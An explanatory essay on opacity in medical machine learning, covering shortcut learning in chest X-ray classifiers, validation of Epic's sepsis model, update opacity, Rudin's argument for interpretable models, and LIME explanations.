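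The verification program needs every weight in the network, so outsiders can't use it while the company keeps the weights secret. This secrecy is the form of opacity that matters here, and the company can end it whenever it likes by giving an inspector the file. The inspector could then prove that a dose never exceeds a limit without understanding what the weights represent or why the network recommends 135 milligrams instead of 150.

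Proofs are much harder to produce for larger networks, and some requirements are hard to state at all. "The other aircraft is straight ahead" is easy to express in numbers, but nobody can write down which combinations of values in a 50,176-pixel image show a tumour, so there is no precise rule for a program to check. Developers can prove something narrower, such as that small changes in brightness never alter the diagnosis of a particular scan, but that diagnosis may have been wrong to begin with.

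A proof also applies only to a description of the world. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a proof may contain mistakes, and that even a correct one doesn't cover circumstances its authors left out of the description. If a faulty sensor reports that an approaching aircraft is flying away, the ACAS Xu network can satisfy every proven rule and still advise the pilot to do nothing.

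## When a system that passed its tests meets different patients

Test results cover only the conditions in which they were collected, but hospitals differ and change over time. Dataset shift is a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it receives in use. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, describes several causes. A hospital may replace its records software, so that the same information arrives in a different format. Wealthier people may move into a poor district, changing the mix of illnesses its hospital treats. A celebrity may announce a rare diagnosis, leading many more people to ask their doctors about it. Accuracy can fall in all these cases even though the model hasn't changed.

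### How a model learns a shortcut

Dataset shift is especially damaging to a model that relies on a shortcut, as the classifier trained on police mugshots probably did. Suppose developers collect chest X-rays from two hospitals to train a network to detect pneumonia. A third of the patients at the first hospital have pneumonia, compared with one in a hundred at the second. Radiographers put a small metal marker on each patient to show left from right, and the two hospitals use different markers.

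1. Training changes the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss. Pneumonia is a faint shadow that varies from patient to patient, while a hospital's marker looks much the same on every image. Weights that respond to the first hospital's marker lower the loss quickly, because a higher score for all of that hospital's patients is closer to the labels on average.
2. The network may go on to learn something about lungs, but the loss function contains no penalty for using the marker as well.
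3. The developers test the network on images that they set aside at random from the same collection. These have the same markers and the same rates of pneumonia, so the shortcut works as well as it did in training.
4. A third hospital uses a marker that resembles the first hospital's, but few of its patients have pneumonia. The network gives them high scores for a reason that has nothing to do with their lungs.

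Testing a network on images held out from training can reveal whether it has merely memorised its training examples, but not whether it relies on a pattern that holds throughout the image collection and nowhere else.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied almost exactly this situation. They gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share of images labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. They trained the same kind of neural network, with about seven million weights, on three sets of images and tested each version on images it had not seen. These were the AUCs:

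| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

A developer with only the pooled images would have reported an AUC of 0.931, but the same network scored 0.733 on NIH patients alone and 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone. In many pairs in the pooled test, the patient with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the other patient from the NIH, and a network can rank these pairs correctly just by recognising the hospital. At the rates above, about 92% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the other images from the NIH. A rule that looked only at the hospital would rank about 73% of pairs correctly and tie on most of the rest, which gives an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues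 got 0.861 for such a rule.

The researchers also trained a network to recognise the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. The metal markers helped, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. Another network sorted 6,254 Mount Sinai images by whether they came from the wards or the emergency department, without an error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards, so even within one hospital a network could use differences between scanners as a shortcut to predicting pneumonia.

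To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues built five collections of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall, and trained a network on each. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network's AUC was 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC was 0.899 on new patients from those hospitals, the highest of the five networks, and 0.641 in Indiana, the lowest of the five.

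Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its figures are imprecise. The network trained on all the available images from both hospitals did better there than either network trained on one hospital's images, so pooling data does not necessarily make a model worse, but it did make the developers' own test greatly overstate how well the network would perform elsewhere. Outside testing revealed the problem, but the researchers noticed the differences between the two departments' scans, which helped to explain it, only when they looked through the images by hand.

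### COVID-19 and the limits of outside testing

Early in the pandemic, many teams trained networks to detect COVID-19 on X-rays of infected patients from one source and uninfected patients from another, so any consistent difference between the sources matched the diagnosis perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a system from 408 positive images, most of them cropped from scientific publications, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. When they tested it on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, it lost half of its predictive performance, and simpler models lost about as much.

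The researchers used heatmaps to find influential parts of the images, then edited those parts to test their influence. In one test, they swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image. The network's estimated odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose about a millionfold, far more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the picture, where they tended to be in the positive images, also raised the estimated odds.

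Outside testing and inspection both helped here, but DeGrave and colleagues warn that outside testing alone can miss a shortcut that works at several hospitals. For example, networks could recognise a patient's sex at new hospitals, so if more men than women had COVID-19 everywhere, a network could gain accuracy at every hospital by recognising men.

Zech and colleagues mention a case that counters the possible reliabilist reply that a clue which works everywhere is a good clue. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, which is visible on an X-ray. A network that detects tubes could do well at hospital after hospital and still miss collapsed lungs in untreated patients who have just arrived in the emergency department. A test on untreated patients would expose the fault without anyone looking inside the network, but someone would first have to think of the tube as a possible clue.

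Some systems perform nearly as well on patients from other places. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reviews six studies, including one of a chest CT system whose AUC was 0.91 where it was developed and 0.90 elsewhere, and one of a prostate MRI program whose AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.91. How people collect the data also matters. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports shortcuts based on image sharpness and contrast in a COVID-19 collection from the computer science community, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek want every hospital in a study to contribute both positive and negative images, so that a model can't infer the diagnosis from the hospital.

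A model's performance can also change within one institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 model on two sets of patients from the same institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on the original set and 0.67 on a set from almost a year later.

### The same test where fewer people are ill

Even a model without shortcuts can mislead doctors when it moves, because the meaning of a positive result depends on how common the illness is. Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%, and doctors use it on 1,000 patients in each of two places:

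| | 20% of patients are ill | 2% of patients are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and flagged | 180 | 18 |
| Well but flagged | 80 | 98 |
| Total flagged | 260 | 116 |
| Share of flagged patients who are ill | 69% | 16% |

In general,

share of flagged patients who are ill = (sensitivity × rate) / (sensitivity × rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − rate))

where the rate is the share of all patients who are ill. A doctor who learned to believe the alerts in the first place would be wrong more than five times in six if she went on believing them in the second. The AUC would not warn her, because it compares ill patients with well ones and doesn't depend on how many there are of each.

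### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis alerts show how much these differences matter. Epic Systems, which sells electronic records software to hospitals, released a model in 2018 that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The first version was a form of logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements and converts the total into a risk. Such a model can be easy to understand, but this one was proprietary, so it was opaque to outsiders more because it was secret than because it was complex.

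In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, but the model's AUC at Michigan was 0.63. At the threshold they tested, the model sent alerts for 18% of all stays and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only about one in eight patients with an alert had sepsis.

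The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to differences in how sepsis was defined. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of federal agencies and excluded scores from after a clinician had acted. The first version of Epic's model also used antibiotics as a predictor. If a doctor orders antibiotics because she suspects an infection and the patient's score then rises, the score partly reflects her own suspicion. Someone who saw antibiotics on the list of inputs could have raised this concern before any validation study.

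Epic disputed the findings in a statement that Jercich quotes in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold and skipped the tuning that hospitals need to do, and that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. Those patients matter, but the choice of threshold doesn't explain the AUC, which covers all thresholds. A higher threshold would have meant fewer false alarms but even more missed cases.

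In 2022 Epic released a second version, which combines many decision trees and which hospitals can retrain on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits and stays at four health systems, all of which had retrained it. To compare them, the researchers found the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases in each:

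| Health system | AUC | Patients with sepsis | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 6.4% | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 3.5% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 1.8% | 35 | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site, and Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86 were about right this time. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than at Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer among its patients. The table also leaves out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, when the model gives no reliable score. In Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases.

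A model's measured accuracy also depends on how sepsis is defined and which patients are included. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested a locally trained copy of the model on 198,494 visits and stays at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system. Its AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis was used. With the definition that gave 0.89 overall, the AUC was only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. Most people in the study went home without being admitted, and they are easier to distinguish from sepsis patients than other seriously ill patients are.

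Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested a version of a sepsis prediction model without local training at three hospitals near Boston, in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. When they took the highest relevant score from each stay, the AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. When they judged the model at each hour on whether it predicted sepsis within the next eight hours, the average AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. The second method is closer to a nurse's experience, because nurses have to respond to an alert without knowing how the stay will end.

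### Updates that users cannot follow

Retraining is the usual remedy for dataset shift, but it replaces a model doctors have come to know with an unfamiliar one. Hatherley calls the resulting problem update opacity, meaning that users can't understand how or why an update has changed a system's reasoning or behaviour.

In his example, a system gives a doctor one diagnosis for a patient. After an update, she sees a second patient who is the same in every relevant respect, and the system gives a different diagnosis. She can't assume the newer diagnosis is better, because extra training data sometimes makes a model less accurate. If two hospitals update their copies separately, the copies can also give different diagnoses for similar patients. The retrained sepsis models already differ in this way. A score of 20 is above the 60% threshold in Michigan but below it at the other three health systems.

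An update can also improve overall accuracy while introducing errors that doctors don't expect. Suppose the old version is right about 900 of 1,000 patients, and the new one corrects 70 old mistakes but makes 40 new ones. The new version is right about 930 patients, but doctors have learned from experience to trust the system in the 40 cases it now gets wrong. Hatherley cites research in which teams of people and machines did much worse just after an update and recovered only as the users learned when to rely on the new version.

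The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some updates before the manufacturer develops them. The manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan", which describes the planned changes, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can release updates that stay within it without a new application for each. This can prevent careless updates, but a plan that required only equal or better accuracy would allow the version with 930 correct answers, and doctors still wouldn't know which 40 patients it had started to get wrong.

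### When results alone are enough

Rodu and Baiocchi (2020), in *When black box algorithms are (not) appropriate*, ask when people can judge an algorithm purely by its results, which they call outcome reasoning. They trace the habit to competitions in which every team gets the same data and a hidden test set decides the ranking. A team whose program fails can adjust it and try again at little cost. Rodu and Baiocchi think outcome reasoning suits a real problem only if it meets four conditions:

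- **Measurement:** people can compare the predictions with what happens.
- **Adaptability:** they can change the algorithm soon enough for the change to help.
- **Resilience:** they can tolerate the errors that build up in the meantime.
- **Agnosis:** they can tolerate an algorithm that may conflict with their beliefs about the problem.

If any of the four conditions fails, people also need to reason about how the model works. Whether the conditions hold depends on who is using it. A trading firm with large reserves might meet all four, while a family that can't afford to lose as much might not. The family might also want to check that the program's investments fit their ethics.

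Sepsis alerts are hard to evaluate because they change the outcomes that hospitals use to judge them. If an alert leads to early treatment and the patient never develops organ damage, the alert may count as a false alarm. If an alert prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of a common definition of sepsis, a doubtful case may count as sepsis and the alert as correct. A randomised trial avoids this problem by comparing deaths between groups with and without the alerts, so nobody has to judge whether each alert was right.

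Adaptability has improved, since hospitals can retrain the second version, whereas users of the first had to wait four years for a replacement. Resilience depends on how staff use the alerts. If nurses go on checking patients as before, a missed alert may leave a patient no worse off than without the model, but if they check less often because they expect an alert, a missed one could kill him. As for agnosis, a nurse can respond to an unexplained alert by examining the patient, while a doctor may want a reason before she gives antibiotics to someone who looks well. The case for outcome reasoning is therefore much stronger when an alert only prompts another look at the patient. Reading the model's weights would not replace testing, because they don't show how many cases the model misses.

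### Local validation and monitoring

Defenders of black boxes can reply that hospitals should test each system on their own patients and keep monitoring it, as London recommends. Testing exposed the weakness of the first sepsis model without anyone having to read its weights. Mass General Brigham tested the second version for over five months before deciding whether to use it. Clinicians did not see the scores, so the alerts could not influence treatment, and Dutta and colleagues detected no decline in performance over that time.

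Many hospitals are less careful. In a 2023 survey of American hospitals, Paige Nong and colleagues found that 61% of those using predictive models had checked their accuracy on local data, and 44% had checked them for bias. These figures rely on hospitals' own reports and may include hospitals that checked a model only once, before launch. Wong, Currey and colleagues report that more than 100 organisations were still using the first version of the sepsis model in August 2025, four years after the poor results from Michigan.

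Small hospitals may have too few cases to notice a decline. The two smallest hospitals in the Mass General Brigham study averaged 51 sepsis cases each in five and a half months. With that many cases, a measured sensitivity of 60% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so a real fall to 50% could go unnoticed for more than a year.

Once a hospital switches on the alerts, it also loses the clean comparison that a silent test provides. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have liked to run both versions of the sepsis model silently side by side, but the four health systems already depended on the alerts to care for patients.

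## Using a model that people can read instead

Epic's first sepsis model was a type of formula that people can read, but the company kept it secret from hospitals. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, counts a formula as a black box if it is secret or too complicated for anyone to follow. She thinks interpretable models should replace both kinds wherever the stakes are high.

### Rudin's case against black boxes

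In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin calls it a myth that a readable model must be less accurate. Her evidence comes mostly from structured data, or tables whose columns mean something to people, such as age or blood pressure. She helped to predict failures in New York's electrical grid from messy records, some over a century old. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. But being able to read the simpler models helped the team find mistakes in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

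She also argues that attaching an explanation to a black box is a poor substitute for using a model people can read. An explanation that matched the black box in every case would make the black box unnecessary, and one that matches it in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%.

Complicated systems also give people more chances to make mistakes. COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of people will have at least one mistake on their form. Rudin reports that three rules about age, sex and previous arrests were about as accurate as COMPAS on data from one Florida county.

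A company can charge for every use of a secret program but can hardly do so for three published rules, so Rudin doesn't expect the market to solve the problem. She suggests a law that would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require sellers to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. She admits that the stricter law could discourage companies from doing useful work if it were applied too broadly.

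London could accept even the stricter law, because it never requires a patient to accept a less accurate system. He and Rudin disagree mainly about how often a readable model will perform as well as a black box. Rudin wrote that she had not yet found a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box, and her proposal would require the seller to prove that such a problem exists.

### Many models that fit equally well

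In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman pointed out that very different formulas often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. But Breiman thought that accurate models usually had to be complex. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) argues that the Rashomon effect shows why accurate models often don't have to be complex.

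Suppose 100 patients have identical records and 30 of them die. No model can tell which 30, so the best it can do is give every patient a risk of 30%. A network with a million weights has no advantage here over a short formula that gives the same figure. When outcomes are this noisy, many models come close to the best possible score. Researchers call these models the Rashomon set:

Rashomon set = all models whose loss is no more than the lowest loss + a chosen margin

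Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, prove that under certain assumptions a large set of similarly accurate models contains simpler ones. Roughly, a complicated curve often has a smoother one close to it, and if every curve near the complicated one is accurate, the smoother one is too.

A developer can't tell from the proof whether the set is large for a particular task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey by Rudin and colleagues, offers a rule of thumb. If several different kinds of algorithm all score about the same on the data, the set is probably large. Rudin also limits the argument to noisy problems. Recognising a chair in a photograph isn't noisy, because a photograph of a chair always shows a chair, and she accepts that very complex networks dominate tasks like this.

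### How two kinds of readable model work

Doctors have long made points-based scores such as qSOFA by hand, choosing the factors and rounding the numbers themselves. A computer can instead search for the card that minimises

error on the training data + λ × number of factors on the card

where λ is the penalty for each extra factor. If λ is 0.01 and the error is the share of people the card misclassifies, the computer adds a factor only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. The search is difficult because people want small whole numbers that they can add in their heads. With ten possible factors and anything from −10 to 10 points for each, there are already about 17 trillion cards. Newer algorithms can rule out most of them without trying each one.

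One card that Rudin presents estimates the risk that a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. People aged 18 to 24 get one point, people aged 40 or over lose one, and various kinds of previous arrest add a point each. A 45-year-old with no previous arrests scores −1, which means a 12% risk, while a 20-year-old with none scores 1, which means a 50% risk.

Points are a crude way to represent a risk that rises gradually. An additive model uses a graph for each factor instead. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, built one that estimates a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. It has 46 graphs for single factors and ten heat maps for pairs of factors. To score a patient, a doctor finds the patient's value on each graph, reads off its height, and adds all the heights to a baseline:

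total = baseline + height for age + height for temperature + …

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

The baseline is −2.197, which on its own gives a risk of 10%. For a woman of 86 with a fever above 41.5°C, age adds 0.35 and the fever adds about 1. If all her other factors add nothing, her total is −2.197 + 0.35 + 1 = −0.847, and her risk is 1 / (1 + e^0.847), or 30%. Without the fever, her risk would be 14%, so her doctor can see how much the fever matters.

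The graph for age is flat from 18 to 50, rises slowly until 66 and then climbs quickly to 90. Ordinary logistic regression on age in years would have to add the same amount for every year. The graph for heart rate was also flat between 40 and 120, and when the researchers checked, they found no patients with a recorded rate in that range. Hospital staff had apparently entered every normal rate as zero.

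### The pneumonia patients with asthma

The pneumonia records came from a large project in the mid-1990s, in which researchers wanted to predict which patients needed hospital care and which could safely be treated at home. Caruana and colleagues used the records of 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died. Neural networks had been the most accurate models in the project. On another of its datasets, one had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

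The project also tested a less accurate system that produced readable rules. One rule was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true of the patients in the records because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that sent asthmatics home because of their low predicted risk would have denied them the treatment that kept their risk low.

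The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining the networks without asthmatic patients, but they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. Perhaps pregnant women also received prompt treatment and so looked low-risk. They therefore chose logistic regression for use with patients, even though it was less accurate. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could change the weight for asthma by hand.

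Two decades later, the additive model showed that they had been right to worry. It assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma. It did the same for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project hadn't noticed. In his abstract for a 2017 AAAS conference, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana adds heart disease to the list and says he believes the old network had learned these patterns too.

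An additive model is easy to edit. Suppose the 86-year-old woman also has asthma, and the asthma graph lowers her total by 0.3. Her risk falls from 30% to 24%. Deleting the graph returns her risk to 30%, and redrawing it so that asthma adds 0.3 raises her risk to 37%.

London doesn't think this case shows that medicine needs readable models. He points out that the prediction was correct for patients who receive standard care, the patients the records describe. How likely they would be to die without that care is a different, causal question. Treatment affected everyone's outcome, not just the asthmatics', and with detailed records of each patient's treatment, even a simple system could have learned that asthmatics are in great danger outside intensive care. Caruana (2022) partly agrees. In his talk slides, he calls the unrepaired model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before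 anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

London is right that reading a model doesn't supply the missing information. Deleting the asthma graph treats asthmatics as average patients, and redrawing it means guessing how much danger they would be in without intensive care. Other graphs may have errors that are hard to see. If patients with very high fevers also received the best care, the temperature graph understates their danger, but the graph still rises with fever, so a doctor would have no reason to question it.

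Still, the readable rules exposed a danger that the usual validation would have missed. The test patients had received the same kind of care as the training patients, so a model that rated asthmatics as low-risk would have scored well. The kind of prospective trial London recommends might have revealed the harm, but only after some asthmatics had gone without the care they needed, and only if there were enough of them to affect the results.

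The researchers could also have run the network twice on the same patient's record, with and without asthma, and compared the predicted risks. They could have repeated this for every factor without understanding any of the network's weights. But in a network the effect of asthma may depend on everything else in the record, so they would have needed to try many kinds of patient. The additive model shows the effect of asthma on one graph, which a doctor can check in a few seconds.

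### Accuracy on patient records

Caruana and colleagues compared several models on the pneumonia data and on a much larger set of records, from which they predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days. These were the AUCs:

| Model | Readable? | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | Yes | 0.854 | 0.780 |
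| Additive model with pairs of factors | Yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost (trees that correct earlier trees) | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The table doesn't include a neural network, but the researchers say that the networks of the 1990s beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on the pneumonia data. That would put them at about 0.86, level with the best additive model.

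The readmission model is only partly readable. It has more than 4,000 terms, so Caruana and colleagues looked at the few that contributed most to each patient's risk. One patient's predicted risk was 93%, mainly because of frequent recent hospital stays. A doctor can follow an explanation like that, but nobody is likely to check 4,000 graphs for another pattern like the one for asthma.

*Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (2023), which Rudin co-wrote, describes computer-designed points cards that predict deaths in intensive care. The cards outperformed OASIS and SAPS II, two scores that hospitals already use, and did about as well as black-box models.

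More recent comparisons are mixed. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box had an AUC of 0.917 and an additive model 0.900, so the black box ranked about 17 more pairs correctly in every thousand. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes an earlier study of 16 tasks in drug research, in which readable models were only slightly less accurate than opaque ones.

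The result also depends on which readable model researchers try. *XNNTab* (2025) tested several on seven standard datasets, using a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses cases or raises false alarms. XGBoost is a widely used black box that combines many decision trees:

| Dataset | XGBoost | Logistic regression | Single decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| CR | 0.716 | 0.701 | 0.645 |
| CA | 0.974 | 0.358 | 0.932 |
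| GE | 0.638 | 0.224 | 0.448 |

On the CA dataset, someone who tried only logistic regression would overestimate how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model, because a decision tree loses much less. Rudin thinks Breiman made this kind of mistake, because the simple models he knew were mostly linear formulas and trees that computers of the time could not optimise well. The GE dataset is harder to reconcile with her view. Logistic regression and the decision tree both did badly on it, and only the researchers' own method, a neural network designed to be readable, came close to XGBoost, with a score of 0.634.

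Newer black boxes don't always beat older ones on hospital data. TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance to make predictions from new tables, averaged 0.854 across 49 datasets in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), against 0.828 for the older XGBoost. But in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), a later version of TabPFN did worse than XGBoost on two large collections of intensive-care records (0.792 against 0.819, and 0.759 against 0.792), though it did better on smaller datasets about diabetes and heart disease. Both models are opaque, so these results can't show that a readable model would do as well, but they give a hospital little reason to assume that the most complex model available will be best for its records.

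Readable models can take more work to build. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found that those that search for a very small model take significantly longer to train. Some extra computing time is justified for a decision that affects thousands of patients. Rudin's weaker proposal seems reasonable on this evidence, because nobody can reliably predict how much accuracy a readable model will lose without trying to build a good one.

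### Scans and Grote's doubts

Points cards don't suit images such as X-rays, because nobody could read a card with a line for each pixel. For images, Rudin favours neural networks that compare parts of a new picture with prototypes, which are parts of pictures from their training. Such a network might classify a bird as a sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of sparrows it has stored. The network uses these similarities to calculate its answer, so they aren't an explanation added afterwards. Rudin reported in 2018 that these networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones from which researchers had built them.

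The philosopher Thomas Grote is more cautious. In *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023), he doubts that regression formulas or decision trees can replace deep networks for tasks such as reading scans. He sees more promise in combining a deep network with readable parts, and discusses a mammography system of this kind built by Alina Barnett, Rudin and others. Radiologists marked the edges of lesions on some of the training images, and the developers penalised the network for relying on irrelevant parts of the images. The system shows which earlier lesions a new one resembles. Its AUC was about 0.84, while the radiologists' was 0.91. Grote notes that it's unclear how an unconstrained network would have compared, so we can't tell from this example how much the readable design reduced accuracy.

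He also questions whether such a system differs sharply from a black box with an added explanation. A radiologist can see which two lesions the system compared, but the measure of similarity comes from a deep network whose steps she can't follow. If she thinks the lesions look different, she can't find out why the system scored them as alike.

Rudin's argument about noisy data is of only limited help with scans, because she treats image recognition as a problem without noise. That description fits pictures of chairs better than mammograms, in which two lesions can look the same although only one is cancer. There may therefore be many equally good models for some medical images, but researchers would have to test this for each task.

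Grote's other doubts apply to simple models as well. He cites research in which people struggled to spot errors even in quite simple models because they had too much information to take in. Medical knowledge is also incomplete, so a doctor who sees an unexpected pattern may not know whether it is a mistake or a discovery. Even so, Grote considers readable design the most promising remedy for opacity. He would rather have a model that works steadily in different hospitals than one that performs very well in some conditions and fails badly in others. But a simple model doesn't always work steadily, as the Michigan results for Epic's first sepsis model showed.

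### Whether doctors make better use of readable models

Even a very accurate system does little good if doctors ignore it. In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) argue that a less accurate model can therefore be better for patients if doctors understand it. They turn London's phrase against him, suggesting that always preferring the more accurate black box may itself be a "lethal prejudice". Their main evidence is research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well. Experts are especially prone to this aversion, which is more common when people find the algorithm opaque or have seen it make a mistake.

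In London's argument, an imaginary opaque program detects 90 of every 100 cancers and a readable one detects 85. If doctors act on 80% of the opaque program's correct warnings and 95% of the readable one's, they treat 72 patients because of the first program and about 81 because of the second. The opaque program keeps its advantage only if doctors follow its warnings at least 94% as often as they follow the readable program's (85/90 ≈ 0.94).

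A readable model can also help doctors allow for things it leaves out. The additive pneumonia model has no graph for pregnancy, so doctors know they must judge that risk themselves when a patient is pregnant. They could learn the same about a black box from a list of its inputs, but the graphs also show how much other conditions raise the risk, which gives them something to compare pregnancy with.

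Hatherley and colleagues report no trial of their own, and the trials of opaque systems only partly support their argument. The clinical officers in Kenya left much good advice unused, but nobody has shown that opacity was the reason. The Taiwanese alerts helped patients even though the doctors couldn't see how the system worked. Doctors may also accept a readable model's mistakes more easily when its reasons look sensible.

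A trial could settle the matter for a given task by assigning some doctors a readable model and others a more accurate opaque one, then comparing their patients' outcomes. Hatherley and colleagues agree that black boxes could bring substantial benefits, so their disagreement with London matters most when a hospital has to choose before anyone has run such a trial. London would choose the more accurate system by default, while Hatherley and colleagues think doctors' ability to understand the readable one can be reason enough to choose it.

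## Explaining a black box after the fact

A hospital that chooses the more accurate black box may still want reasons for its outputs. A second program can provide them by analyzing how the black box behaves, without changing its accuracy. Such a post hoc explanation is useful only if it describes the black box correctly, and researchers have found several ways to test this.

### LIME: a simple model of one case

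LIME, which produced the list of flu symptoms in Creel's example, comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?* It works in five steps:

1. Describe the case in terms a person understands, such as the symptoms in a record, the words in a document or the patches of an image.
2. Make many altered copies of the case by removing some of these parts at random.
3. Run the black box on each copy and note the output.
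4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
5. Fit a short weighted sum that comes as close as possible to the black box's outputs, with errors on the heavily weighted copies counting most.

Suppose a black box estimates the chance that a patient with a fever and a cough has flu. With only two symptoms, LIME can try every version of her record:

| Symptoms in the record | Black box's estimate |
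|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Fever only | 20% |
| Cough only | 30% |
| Both | 80% |

If her own record has a weight of 1, the records with one symptom 0.5 each, and the record with neither 0.25, the best-fitting sum is

chance of flu = −7.8 + 36.7 (if fever) + 46.7 (if cough)

This gives 75.6% for the patient, which is close to the true output of 80%, but it gives a negative probability for someone with neither symptom. The symptoms raise the black box's estimate much more together than separately, and a plain sum can't express that. The numbers also depend on the weights. If the altered records had weights of 0.1 and 0.01, fever would be worth 46.4 points and cough 56.4, even though the black box hadn't changed.

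A real record has too many parts for LIME to try every combination, so it tries a random sample of them. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that this sampling makes the explanations uncertain, so two runs on the same patient can produce different lists.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models whose workings they already knew. These models used at most ten words to judge whether a product review was favourable, and LIME found more than 90% of the words that mattered. The researchers also showed that LIME can expose a shortcut. One program sorted online messages about atheism and Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out messages, but LIME's explanations featured words such as "Posting", which came from the headers. The program's accuracy was 57.3% on web pages from other sources. A second version, trained without many of the misleading words, did worse on the original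 messages (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%). Most people without training in machine learning could pick the better version after reading explanations from both.

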